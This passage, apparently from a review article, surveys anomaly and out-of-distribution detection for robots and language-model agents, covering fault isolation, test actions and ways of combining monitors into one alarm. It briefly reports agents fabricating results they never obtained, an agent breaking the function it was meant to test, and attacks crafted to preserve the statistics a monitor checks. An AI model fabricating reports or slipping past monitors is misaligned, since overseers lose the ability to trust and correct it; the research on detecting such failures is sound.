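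Suppose an update changed the accepted format from a hyphen to a comma. An agent that had always used hyphens would receive wrong counts, but the records would be unchanged, so the anomaly would be sensory. If a tool for deleting records dropped the same filter, it would delete records the agent meant to keep, and the anomaly would be semantic.

### Outside which distribution?

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines OOD detection for large language models as recognising inputs that deviate significantly from the training distribution or the "expected operational domain". The operational domain, which resembles the operational design domain of a self-driving car, is often the only practical reference. The designers of a simulated robot can record every step of its training, but a language model learns from books, websites and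 code, which according to the paper already cover a vast range of scenarios.

The training text is too large to inspect, and many developers do not publish it. Even a complete copy would not show which inputs are familiar to the model. A model may have read a tool's manual without ever calling the tool, or may have learned to use a version that no longer exists. The instructions and tools for a particular job usually arrive only after training.

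"Outside the distribution" therefore often has to mean unlike a set of recorded normal runs. This is a much narrower standard, so a detector may flag an ordinary request because nobody made it during the recording period. Normal runs also vary. When Kraishan had the same model attempt the same task twice without any fault, the runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a detector that flagged every departure from a recorded run would raise many false alarms.

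### Pop-ups, accidental clicks and lost connections

Sun and colleagues took 369 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a virtual computer, and ran them under nine everyday disturbances. The table shows the share of tasks completed by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing agent in their comparison, and by their improved version of it.

| Disturbance | What it alters | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Improved version |
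|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-up windows | observation | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Changed screen resolution | observation | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Marks on the screen | observation | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Subtitles | observation | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Overlapping applications | observation | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Accidental click | transition | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Minimised application | transition | 20.8% | 24.5% |
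| No network | state | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Login check | state | 10.5% | 20.2% |

The harm varied more within the groups than between them. Pop-ups more than halved the success rate, while marks on the screen barely affected it. The agents also failed in different ways. When an accidental click opened a menu, an agent might start working on the menu or assume its own last action had opened it. Without a network connection, agents kept repeating actions that could not work.

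The improved version adds an "onlooker", a second model that describes each change on the screen for the agent. Before the task starts, the onlooker also compares the screen with a list of known errors and can request a restart. Sun and colleagues also trained the agent on 128 of the benchmark's own tasks. Average success across the nine disturbances rose from 18.1% to 22.3%. But success rose almost as much with no disturbance, so much of the gain probably comes from general improvement in the agent. The clear exceptions are pop-ups and login checks.

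AgentHijack measures completed tasks, so it does not show how often the onlooker detects a disturbance or raises a false alarm. A list of known errors also offers no protection against unlisted ones. The models compared are now old and failed at least three-quarters of the tasks under ideal conditions, so their scores are a poor guide to newer agents.

### TrajAD: finding the step where a run went wrong

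A monitor can also read the agent's record of a run, which consists of its reasoning, its actions and the replies it received. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to decide whether such a record contains an anomaly and to locate the first wrong step, so that the agent can go back to the step before it and try again.

They started with 34,436 sound runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and embodied AI (tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated world). To create anomalies, they altered one step of a run and had a language model write the rest. This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, divided about equally into three types:

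- In a task failure, faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call ruins the task.
- In an inefficient run, the agent succeeds but wastes steps on loops or detours.
- In an unwarranted continuation, the agent carries on although the task is already finished or has become impossible.

Of the three types of anomaly TrajAD detects, only unwarranted continuation involves a change in the agent's surroundings, such as a missing tool. The other two are mistakes an agent can make in a familiar environment, so most of what TrajAD detects is neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly.

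Liu and colleagues paired each anomalous run with its original and trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on 90% of the data. They also trained a version on data without embodied tasks and tested it only on those tasks. In the table, F1 is the average of the scores for normal and anomalous runs. An error counts as located if the detector identifies the right step and describes the error in words similar to the reference answer.

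| Test | Detector | F1 | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five domains | Qwen3-4B without training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| All five domains | Qwen3-8B without training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| All five domains | TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Embodied tasks | Qwen3-4B without training | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Embodied tasks | TrajAD trained on the other four domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Embodied tasks | TrajAD trained on all five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |

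The trained models' ability to detect errors transferred almost completely to the domain left out of training, but they were worse at locating errors there. The untrained models may be better at locating errors than their very low scores suggest, because they had never seen how the reference answers describe errors.

The embodied tasks were new to the detector, but their errors belonged to the same three types it had been trained on, and Liu and colleagues inserted them by the same method. A language model wrote the end of every anomalous run, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style, and that ability would also transfer to a new domain. Testing TrajAD on errors that agents make on their own would show how much this matters.

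TrajAD misclassified about one run in six. Half of the test runs were anomalous, which is far more than most operators would expect. If one run in 20 were anomalous and the detector misclassified normal and anomalous runs at the same rate, about four alarms in five would be false.

### Dream2Discern: predicting failure before the end

In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use only the part of a run recorded so far to predict whether a group of cooperating language-model agents will fail. When they changed an action or a tool's reply in failed runs and let the agents continue, 85.7% of the new runs succeeded. They had reason to avoid such edited runs, because the original label, "failed", would have been wrong for most of them.

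Their detector is a language model with an added output that gives a failure score between 0 and 1 after every step. After a short period of ordinary training on labelled runs, two steps alternate:

1. In the "dream" step, the program searches for a small temporary change $V$ to the model's internal weights that makes its predictions worse:

$$V^\star = \arg\max_{V \in \mathcal{U}} L(\Theta, V)$$

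Here $L$ is the prediction error on a batch of recorded runs, $\Theta$ stands for the parameters being trained, and $\mathcal{U}$ limits the size and complexity of the change. The program finds an approximate solution.

2. In the "discern" step, the program keeps $V$ in place and adjusts $\Theta$ to reduce the error. It then discards $V$.

The detector therefore trains on harder versions of the same runs, and nobody has to record or label new ones. In one coding run, an agent that was supposed to test a correct median function replaced it with a maximum function. The detector predicted failure at that step, two steps before the test failed.

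Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 332 runs from AFTraj-2K, which covers mathematics, coding and tool use, and on 216 runs from StepShield. In StepShield, an agent fails when it breaks a policy, and the test runs come from types of incident that were not in the training data. SAFE is the failure detector originally built for robots, here trained on the same kind of language model.

| Detector | AFTraj-2K: AUROC | AFTraj-2K: accuracy | StepShield: AUROC | StepShield: accuracy |
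|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge | 0.71 | 64% | 0.96 | 87% |
| SAFE, 8 billion parameters | 0.93 | 86% | 0.79 | 62% |
| Dream2Discern, 8 billion parameters | 0.96 | 91% | 0.94 | 88% |

Most of this accuracy comes from ordinary training on labelled runs. Two sizes of the detector reached 90 to 91% on AFTraj-2K and 85 to 88% on StepShield without the dream step, compared with 90 to 92% and 88 to 90% with it. But to catch 95% of failures, the larger detector would also wrongly flag 32% of the successful runs in AFTraj-2K and 53% of the clean runs in StepShield.

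TrajAD and Dream2Discern learn from labelled examples of what can go wrong. Their results show that a model can recognise known kinds of error in new runs, and to some extent in new domains, but not that it would detect an unfamiliar environment, since a changed tool may produce runs unlike any of the labelled failures. As with robots, predicting failure and detecting a shift are different tasks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also describe OAT, a method that learns only from successful runs, but it is meant to locate errors in runs already known to have failed.

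### Wrong answers in the right format

Kraishan tested whether agents notice faulty tools without a separate monitor. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, and in most runs a single tool call went wrong. The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of cases when it contained an error message, but in only 58.8% when it contained a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked. As a detector of plausible wrong values, the agents would have an AUROC of about 0.66. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no significant difference.

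These wrong values are sensory anomalies, because Kraishan altered only the reply and left the underlying data as they would be after a successful call. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6 and 26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained, typically after accepting bad data when it first saw them.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, changed how a tool behaved but kept its replies in the normal format. Their agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. The faulty catalogue might ignore one condition, or join two with "or" instead of "and". Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59 to 89%. Similar faults occur in public research databases.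 Of 15 such databases, 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request, and one returned a count 691 times too large.

Rules learned from normal replies were useless here because a wrong count is still an ordinary number, just as a delayed sensor reading is still an ordinary reading. The rules raised an alarm in 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the normal ones.

Dip and colleagues instead had the program that runs the agent's tool calls send extra queries to test whether the counts were consistent:

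$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose 100 records describe human samples, 30 of them from the liver. A working catalogue returns 30 records for human liver samples, 70 for other human samples and 100 for all human samples. A catalogue that ignores the organ returns 100 for each query, so the first two counts add up to 200 instead of 100.

When the program withheld counts that failed this test, the open models' wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, so the improvement came from the models declining to answer. When the program only warned the agents, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. The test can miss a fault if the wrong counts still add up. On six types of fault that Dip and colleagues designed after completing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

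The agents in these counting tests only read data, so the faults are closer to a faulty sensor than to an icy road. A tool that reports success but writes the wrong thing would be closer to the icy road. For such tools, Dip and colleagues propose reading each record back after changing it, but they say this check is untested.

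## Can an agent tell which kind of anomaly has occurred?

An agent often cannot tell which kind of anomaly has occurred, even when it has correctly detected one, because sensory and semantic anomalies can produce exactly the same observations. The right response to one kind may be harmful if the other has occurred.

### A drifting sensor or a steady wind

Take again the agent that moves along a line by adding its action to its position. It starts at zero. In one case, its position sensor drifts, so the error in its reading grows by 0.1 at every step. In the other, the sensor works, but a steady wind pushes the agent 0.1 to the right at every step. With $x$ for the true position, $o$ for the reading and $a$ for the action, the two cases are:

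$$\text{drift:}\quad x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t, \qquad o_t = x_t + 0.1\,t$$

$$\text{wind:}\quad x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + 0.1, \qquad o_t = x_t$$

In both cases, the readings follow the same rule:

$$o_{t+1} = o_t + a_t + 0.1$$

The anomaly is easy to detect because a dynamics model has a residual of 0.1 at every step, whereas with a constant offset the residual disappears after one step. But the first reading is the same under the drift and the wind, so the policy chooses the same action, which leads to the same second reading, and so on. The records of observations and actions are identical, so no test on them can separate the drift from the wind, however long the agent waits. Random noise makes no difference if it follows the same distribution in both cases.

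The right responses differ, as the agent's true position after 50 steps shows.

| Response | Action at each step | Position with the drifting sensor | Position in the wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the reading at zero | −0.1 | −5 | 0 |
| Ignore the reading and stay put | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct for half the change | −0.05 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Both anomalies can also occur together. A drift of 0.03 and a wind of 0.07 would again produce the same readings, because the readings depend only on the sum. If the agent's designers believe that drifting sensors are nine times as common as steady winds, the agent can start with odds of nine to one in favor of drift. The odds will still be nine to one after a million steps, because every reading is equally likely under both explanations.

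### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

A theory of novelty can give the two cases different names without helping the agent to distinguish them. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate three places where something can be new. A world state $\check w$ is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold $\delta_w$ from every state $w$ in the agent's past experience $E$:

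$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, \check w) > \delta_w$$

$D_w$ measures how much two states differ in ways that matter to the task. An observation novelty passes the same kind of test, applied to sensor data. An agent novelty is an input that the agent cannot match to anything it knows, or that it marks as new. Combinations of the three types of novelty have their own names.

| Case | New in the world | New in the observation | New to the agent | Term |
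|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind that the agent detects | yes | yes | yes | unanimous novelty |
| Sensor drift that the agent detects | no | yes | yes | faux novelty |
| Wind that the agent misses | yes | yes | no | ignored novelty |
| A change that never affects the readings | yes | no | no | imperceptible novelty |

The cases in the first two rows look the same to the agent. Boult and colleagues state that, in general, only an oracle with access to the true states of the world can determine that a world state is novel. The name "faux" is also misleading, because the fault it describes can leave the agent five units from where it should be.

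The theory does help decide when a diagnosis is useful. Boult and colleagues tested a Cartpole agent that simulates each possible push and chooses the better one. When they changed the real physics, the agent kept simulating the old physics. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of the pushes did not make it perform worse, but a steady horizontal force did, because it changes which way the agent should push. In this task, an agent therefore needs to diagnose the horizontal force but not a reasonable change in gravity.

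In this theory, whether something is new depends on the agent's history, so wind is not new to an agent that trained in it. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) objects that this prevents comparing two agents on the same novelty unless they have had identical experiences, and instead defines novelty by changes to the environment. That definition is suitable for designing tests, but a deployed agent has only its own readings to judge from.

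### Which residuals react to which faults

In fault detection and isolation, control engineers have long treated detecting a fault and working out which fault has occurred (isolation) as separate problems. A sensor fault makes a measurement wrong, an actuator fault keeps a command from having its full effect, and a process fault changes the rest of the system, as when a pipe leaks. Sensor faults correspond to sensory anomalies, and actuator and process faults correspond to semantic anomalies.

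The standard method uses several residuals that react to different faults. According to *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020), one fault is isolable from another if some residual reacts to the first but not to the second. For example, a car might have two speed sensors, A and B, and a dynamics model that predicts how its speed should change when it brakes.

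| Residual | Sensor A faulty | Sensor B faulty | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A compared with the model | reacts | – | reacts |
| Sensor B compared with the model | – | reacts | reacts |
| Sensor A compared with sensor B | reacts | reacts | – |

With only the first two residuals, the car can tell a fault in A from a fault in B. But if only the first residual raises an alarm, the road is still a possible cause, because a slight loss of grip may leave the second residual just below its threshold. If the third residual raises an alarm, the road can't be the only cause, because a slippery road affects both sensors equally. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) describes a simulated system with this problem, in which two residuals could separate two sensor faults from each other but could not rule out a fault in the system's input until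 a third residual was added.

The agent on the line has one sensor and so only one residual, which responds to both drift and wind. A second position sensor would separate them, because the two readings would differ only if the first sensor was drifting. This works only if the sensors are independent. If cold makes both of the car's speed sensors read low by the same amount, their readings still match each other but not the model's prediction, as they would on a slippery road. Redundant systems also make a spacecraft bigger, heavier and more expensive, according to Fred Hadaegh, who supervised a project on spacecraft faults at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and spoke to the science magazine Cosmos.

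### When several faults occur at once

Simultaneous faults are harder to isolate, because together they can imitate another fault. Taheri, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning*, represent each fault by a signature, the direction in which a small fault moves the system's measurements and their rates of change. They prove that a fault is isolable exactly when its signature is not a combination of the other faults' signatures:

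$$\theta_{\min}(F_i, \Pi_i) > 0$$

$F_i$ is the line along the signature of fault $i$, $\Pi_i$ is the space that the other signatures span, and $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between them.

Suppose three faults have the signatures (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one fault can occur at a time, the direction of the change identifies it. If several can occur together, a change along (1, 1) could be the third fault or the first two in equal measure, so none of the three is isolable. The angle between signatures depends on the state of the system, so a fault may be isolable at one moment and not at another. When the angle is very small, isolation is possible in theory, but a little noise is enough to make one fault look like another.

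This condition appears to give the wrong answer for the drift and the wind. A sensor error changes the reading and a wind changes the reading's rate of change, so their signatures are at right angles and the condition counts both faults as isolable. But the signature describes a sensor error at a single moment and leaves out how fast the error grows. A growing error changes the rate exactly as a wind does. The condition also compares faults only with each other, not with the agent's uncertainty about its true position. A test of whether drift can be isolated has to include both the error's growth and this uncertainty.

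### Limits on how a fault can behave

Knowledge about the faults can replace a second sensor. If the maker of the position sensor guarantees a drift of no more than 0.01 per step, the wind must account for at least 0.09 of the observed 0.1. The agent can then hold its reading at zero for 50 steps and end up at most 0.5 from its starting point. The pattern of the extra movement over time may also help. If the sensor is known to drift smoothly and the movement comes in gusts, the wind is the better explanation.

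Such limits are based on known faults, and an unanticipated fault may exceed them. A water leak could make the sensor drift ten times as fast as its maker thought possible, and the agent would mistake the drift for an effect of the wind.

Research on illusory attacks, which alter an agent's observations in ways that are hard to detect, shows that an adversary may preserve the statistics a monitor checks. Readings that pass every check are therefore weaker evidence of a healthy sensor when someone has a reason to deceive the agent. More checks on the same readings may not help, but a source of information that the adversary cannot reach might.

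### Isolation usually takes longer than detection

Even when two faults leave different records, telling them apart can take far more data than detecting that something is wrong. Suppose a car's residual normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a brake fault raises the mean to 1.0, and an icy road raises it to 1.2. If the residuals are independent and bell-shaped, the log odds in favour of the true explanation grow at each step by, on average, half the squared difference between the two means. When the brakes are at fault, the log odds grow by 0.5 per step against "no fault" but by only 0.02 per step against "icy road". The car would therefore need about 9 steps to reach odds of 100 to 1 (a natural logarithm of 4.6) that something is wrong, and about 230 steps to reach the same odds that the brakes are the cause.

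The statistician Igor Nikiforov founded the theory of detecting and identifying changes together in 1995. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain that his rules must decide both when to raise an alarm and which of $N$ listed changes to name. He required a long average time before any false alarm or false isolation (naming the wrong change), and looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay. He later limited the probability of a false isolation directly and proposed a version of CUSUM for several possible changes.

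These results assumed independent observations, which agents rarely have. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 2000. His rule computes a score $G_i$ for each listed change, the logarithm of how much better that change explains recent data than "no change" does, at the most favourable starting time. It raises an alarm when the leading score exceeds both zero and every rival score by a margin $a$:

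$$G_i - \max\left(0,\; \max_{\ell \neq i} G_\ell\right) \ge a$$

Under certain conditions, when errors are very rare, no other rule with the same error rate is much faster than this one. But if the list contains both the drift and the wind, their scores are always equal, so neither ever leads and the rule never reports an anomaly that an ordinary detector would flag at once. An agent should therefore raise a general alarm first and name the cause later, if it can.

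Nikiforov's and Lai's rules also need a complete list of possible changes, which designers of OOD detectors don't have. Suppose worn tyres, which are not on the car's list, raise the average residual to 1.5. This is closer to the icy road's 1.2 than to the brakes' 1.0, so after about 60 steps the evidence would favour ice over brakes by 100 to 1, although neither is the cause. The car can catch this error by checking how well the leading explanation fits, since an average of 1.5 is too high for ice as well. It can then report an unknown cause instead of ice.

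### Test actions

Unlike a passive monitor, an agent can act and watch what happens. Suppose the agent on the line chooses the action 1 at every step but moves only 0.9. Its motor may be delivering 90% of each command, or a headwind may be pushing it back by 0.1 each step. Both causes produce the same records as long as it keeps choosing 1. If it chooses 0 instead, it will stay where it is if the motor is weak, but slide back by 0.1 if there is a headwind.

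Engineers call this active fault diagnosis. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) explains that the test signal typically has to disturb the system's useful output as little as possible. *Active Fault Diagnosis for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Heirung and Mesbah, 2018) names feedback controllers as one of the main reasons normal operating data may not reveal a fault. This happened in Cartpole, where the agent's corrections hid the disturbances from a detector that monitored only states.

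A suitable test may not exist. Raimondo, Braatz and Scott's *Active Fault Diagnosis using Moving Horizon Input Design* describes methods that compute an input guaranteed to identify the fault "whenever such an input exists". Pushing along the line cannot distinguish drift from wind, because both add 0.1 to the reading at each step, whatever the push. If the agent can clamp itself to the ground, it can distinguish them. The wind can no longer move it, so its reading will stay constant if wind was the cause, but will rise by 1 over the next ten steps if the sensor is drifting.

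Gentle tests are safer but less informative. If a motor has lost half its power, a test push of 1 falls short by 0.5. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, that shortfall is five standard deviations, so one push is enough. A push of 0.1 falls short by only 0.05, or half a standard deviation, so the agent has to repeat it 100 times for equally strong evidence. Some tests are dangerous when the suspicion is correct. Braking hard shows whether a road is icy, but on ice it may also start a skid.

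Waiting can be dangerous too, as when a spacecraft with an unknown fault is heading towards an obstacle. A Caltech team led by James Ragan developed the s-FEAST algorithm for this situation, described in *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance*. It simulates many possible futures and selects actions that help to diagnose the fault while limiting the probability of entering an unsafe state. The researchers tested it on a robot that glides on air bearings, almost without friction, and was on a collision course with a model comet. The robot identified its fault and avoided the collision. According to the summary in *AI Space Cortex* (2025), s-FEAST isolated faults faster and avoided collisions more reliably than passive diagnosis or a greedy choice of tests.

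In a network with spare routes, an agent can also test for faults by sending the same data another way, which can show whether an instrument or a router has failed. In *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures*, Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2019) note that designers usually choose a system's sensors for controlling it, not for diagnosing it. Their program plans sequences of actions that narrow down the possible faults. They tried it on a physical model of a satellite's data network, in which up to six instruments send data through routers to a memory unit.

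Software agents could often test more easily than robots. An agent that suspects that its "delete" tool only archives files can create an empty file, delete it and look in the archive. If it is unsure whether a payment tool counts in dollars or cents, it can transfer "1" to an account it controls, risking at most a dollar. It then has to check the balance with a different tool, because the payment tool's reply may repeat the error. The agent still has to consider the worst outcome under every explanation before it tests. If the delete tool has started ignoring its filters, a test on one empty file could delete all the others.

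### Matching the response to the cause

The table gives plausible responses for a car, and what may go wrong if the diagnosis is mistaken.

| Suspected cause | Response | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor | distrust it and steer by the others | the car ignores a real change that only this sensor detected |
| Fog that affects every camera | slow down | lost time |
| Weak brakes or a slippery road | change to a controller that brakes earlier and more gently | the car responds to a false reading |
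| Familiar objects in a misleading combination | ask a person or a slower model | a delay, possibly in a bad place |
| Unknown | stop if there is a safe place, otherwise slow down and ask | an unnecessary interruption |

Some of these responses need preparation long before an alarm. Hodge and colleagues list human intervention, safe fallback mechanisms and a filter that overrides planned actions, and warn that OOD detection affects the architecture of the whole system. For example, a car can switch to an icy-road controller only if it already has one, and can ignore one camera only if its policy works without that camera.

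The agent does not always need to settle on one cause. For example, slowing down is sensible whether the ice is on the camera or on the road. When the best responses conflict, the agent has to weigh how likely each explanation is and how bad each mistake would be. *Bayesian sequential change diagnosis* (2007) formalizes this with separate penalties for delay, false alarms and naming the wrong change.

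Suppose the agent on the line faces a 90% chance that its sensor is drifting and a 10% chance of wind. If only the distance from its starting point matters, it should ignore the reading and stay put. After 50 steps it will be 0.5 units away on average, compared with 4.5 if it moves to keep the reading at zero. But if there is a drop three units away on either side, staying put carries a 10% chance of going over the edge. Correcting for half the change in the reading leaves the agent 2.5 units away under either explanation. Only this last response is safe in both cases, and it stops being safe after 60 steps, so it gives the agent only a little more time to find out more or ask for help.

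Asking a person helps only if they have information that the agent lacks. An operator who sees the same readings on a screen cannot distinguish drift from wind any better than the agent can, but one who can see the agent through a window has independent evidence.

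## How can several detectors be combined into one monitor?

A car that has to detect both ice on its camera and ice on the road will probably run several detectors, and it needs a rule for turning their scores into one alarm. Adding the raw scores does not work because they are on different scales. DEXTER's isolation forests produce scores between 0 and 1, while the squared Mahalanobis distance for the car's two speed sensors reached 20, so the isolation forest would have little effect on the sum of the two.

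### Scores on a common scale

The ranking used in conformal prediction solves the problem of units. It turns each new score $v$ into a p-value by comparing it with the scores $v_1, \dots, v_n$ that the same detector gave to $n$ normal cases:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : v_i \ge v\}}{n + 1}$$

If four of 99 normal scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. A p-value means the same thing for every detector, because under normal conditions a value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, so a designer with 99 normal cases cannot set a threshold below 1%.

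Before ranking, the designer has to decide whether high scores, low scores or both are suspicious. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) combines three signals from a robot's planned actions: how much successive plans disagree, how large the planned movements are, and how large the executed ones are. It adds the signals with adjustable weights, rescales the total using percentiles of the training data, and uses the result as a rough label for training a failure detector. Unusually large movements may indicate flailing, and unusually small ones may mean the robot is stuck. If all the weights are positive, small movements lower the total, so a stuck robot looks safer. A two-sided p-value, which is small for both extremes, would avoid this.

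A new score must also be compared with normal scores from the same point in the task. In LunarLander, several detectors' scores rose during normal flights, so a late score would look anomalous if ranked among early ones. Ma and colleagues use a threshold that changes over the course of the task, based on successful runs.

### Any alarm, the average or a combined test

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever any of its detectors does. Suppose eight independent detectors each raise a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. The chance that at least one of them does so is

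$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%.$$

Sentinel combines its two detectors this way, so it raised more false alarms than either detector alone when its robots closed boxes.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false positive rate by the number of detectors. To keep the total at or below 1%, each of the eight detectors may raise an alarm only when its p-value is at most 0.125%. The chance of at least one false alarm is never greater than the sum of the detectors' separate chances, so the total cannot exceed 1%, however the detectors depend on each other. The shares can also be unequal. A designer who worries most about the brakes could give 0.3% to the dynamics model and 0.1% to each of the others.

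Taking the maximum of the scores applies the same rule, because once the scores are on a common scale, the highest one passes a threshold exactly when at least one of them does.

If scores follow a bell curve, the correction raises each detector's threshold from 2.3 to 3.0 standard deviations above the mean for normal episodes. The amount of data needed grows much more, because a p-value of 0.125% requires at least 799 normal episodes, compared with 99 for a single detector at 1%.

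Averaging requires no such correction, but it dilutes a fault that only one detector can detect, as it does across DEXTER's dimensions. A rise of 0.2 in one of eight scores raises the average by 0.025. Averaging works better when a fault raises all the scores a little, because their random variations partly cancel. Fisher's method, a classical test, is a compromise. It adds up the logarithms of the p-values,

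$$F = -2 \sum_{j=1}^{8} \ln p_j,$$

so one extremely small p-value can still have a large effect.

The table compares the three rules for eight independent detectors whose scores follow bell curves. Each rule has a total false positive rate of 1%.

| Rule | Chance of detection if one score rises by 3 standard deviations | Chance of detection if all eight rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 69% |
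| Fisher's method | 30% | 63% |
| Bonferroni or maximum | 50% | 16% |

Bonferroni is better suited to anomalies that may affect only one detector, such as ice on the camera, while the average is better suited to those that may affect all of them, such as a collision that shakes the whole car.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

Detectors that monitor the same data are rarely independent. A gust of wind or a rare but normal manoeuvre may raise all eight scores at once, so the "any alarm" rule has a false alarm rate below 7.7%. If all eight detectors were identical, the rate would be 1%. The Bonferroni correction would lower it to 0.125%, which is within the 1% limit but wastes much of the monitor's sensitivity.

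The other rules fail in a more dangerous way, by producing more false positives than intended. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, random variations cancel much less, and an average with a threshold meant for independent detectors has a false positive rate of about 14% instead of 1%. Fisher's method counts the same evidence repeatedly, so with eight copies of one detector, it raises an alarm whenever that detector's p-value is below 0.135.

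Designers can avoid assuming independence by calibrating the combined score. They run all eight detectors on the same normal episodes, combine the scores with the chosen rule, and set the threshold from the results. Shared false alarms then appear in the calibration data as often as they do in use. With a single combined score, 99 normal episodes are again enough for a 1% threshold. But changing any detector means recalibrating the whole monitor.

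### Hundreds of chances for a false alarm

A monitor that checks every step repeats the same problem over time. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 independent steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

Eight independent detectors make 4,000 checks in those 500 steps, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 98%. A Bonferroni correction across all 4,000 checks would lower the p-value threshold for each one to 0.00025%, and each detector would need nearly 400,000 normal scores to produce a p-value that low.

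If the agent works in episodes, its designers can avoid this by calibrating on the highest combined score in each normal episode. But a warehouse robot that runs for months has no natural episodes, and a threshold that its normal scores would almost never pass by chance in that time would be very high. Sequential tests address this by accumulating evidence and limiting false alarms over the whole period. CUSUM also accumulates evidence, but the usual way of setting its threshold depends on episode length.

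### Betting against normal conditions

A conformal test martingale is a sequential test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that each new p-value will be small. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by $1.5 - p$, so a p-value of 0.05 turns 1 into 1.45 and a p-value of 0.95 turns it into 0.55. In normal conditions, p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler has no advantage. Large wealth is therefore evidence that conditions have changed.

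Ville's inequality makes this precise. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the chance that the wealth $M_t$ *ever* reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$:

$$\mathbb{P}(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, even if it runs forever.

This method delays detection. The bet above can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most 1.5 per step, so even the most extreme fault takes 12 steps to raise it from 1 to 100. In normal conditions, the wealth also tends to shrink by about 4% per step, because a 50% loss outweighs a 50% gain. After 1,000 normal steps, it would typically be so small that an extreme fault would take about 120 steps to trigger the alarm.

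Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, reduce this problem by spreading the wealth over three choices: betting on small p-values, betting on large ones, and not betting. They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every step and raises an alarm when their combined wealth reaches $c$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \frac{M_t}{M_i} \ge c$$

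This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to the first false alarm is at least $c$ steps. The experiments set $c$ to 20,000, which is only about seven minutes for a robot that checks 50 times a second.

Prinster and colleagues measured detection delays on three datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, their test with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm took 116 to 190 observations on average to detect the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts version took 102 to 156. An earlier method that tracks prediction failures directly, with the same 1% limit, took 537 to 803.

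With eight detectors, a designer can give each its own gambler and raise each gambler's target from 100 to 800, which is the Bonferroni correction again. For the simple bet, this adds at least five steps to the delay. Alternatively, the designer can combine the scores first and bet on the result, but separate gamblers let an operator see which detector produced the evidence.

### WATCH: adapting to harmless change

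An ordinary martingale will eventually raise an alarm for any lasting change that affects its p-values, including harmless ones. WATCH is designed to adapt to mild covariate shift, in which familiar inputs become more or less common, and to raise an alarm for harsher changes. Its main test monitors prediction errors. A second test monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, the main test begins to give its normal cases different weights:

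$$p = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{1}\{v_i \ge v\}, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ describe how common the input $x_i$ is before and after the shift, and the sum includes the new case. A classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones estimates the ratio.

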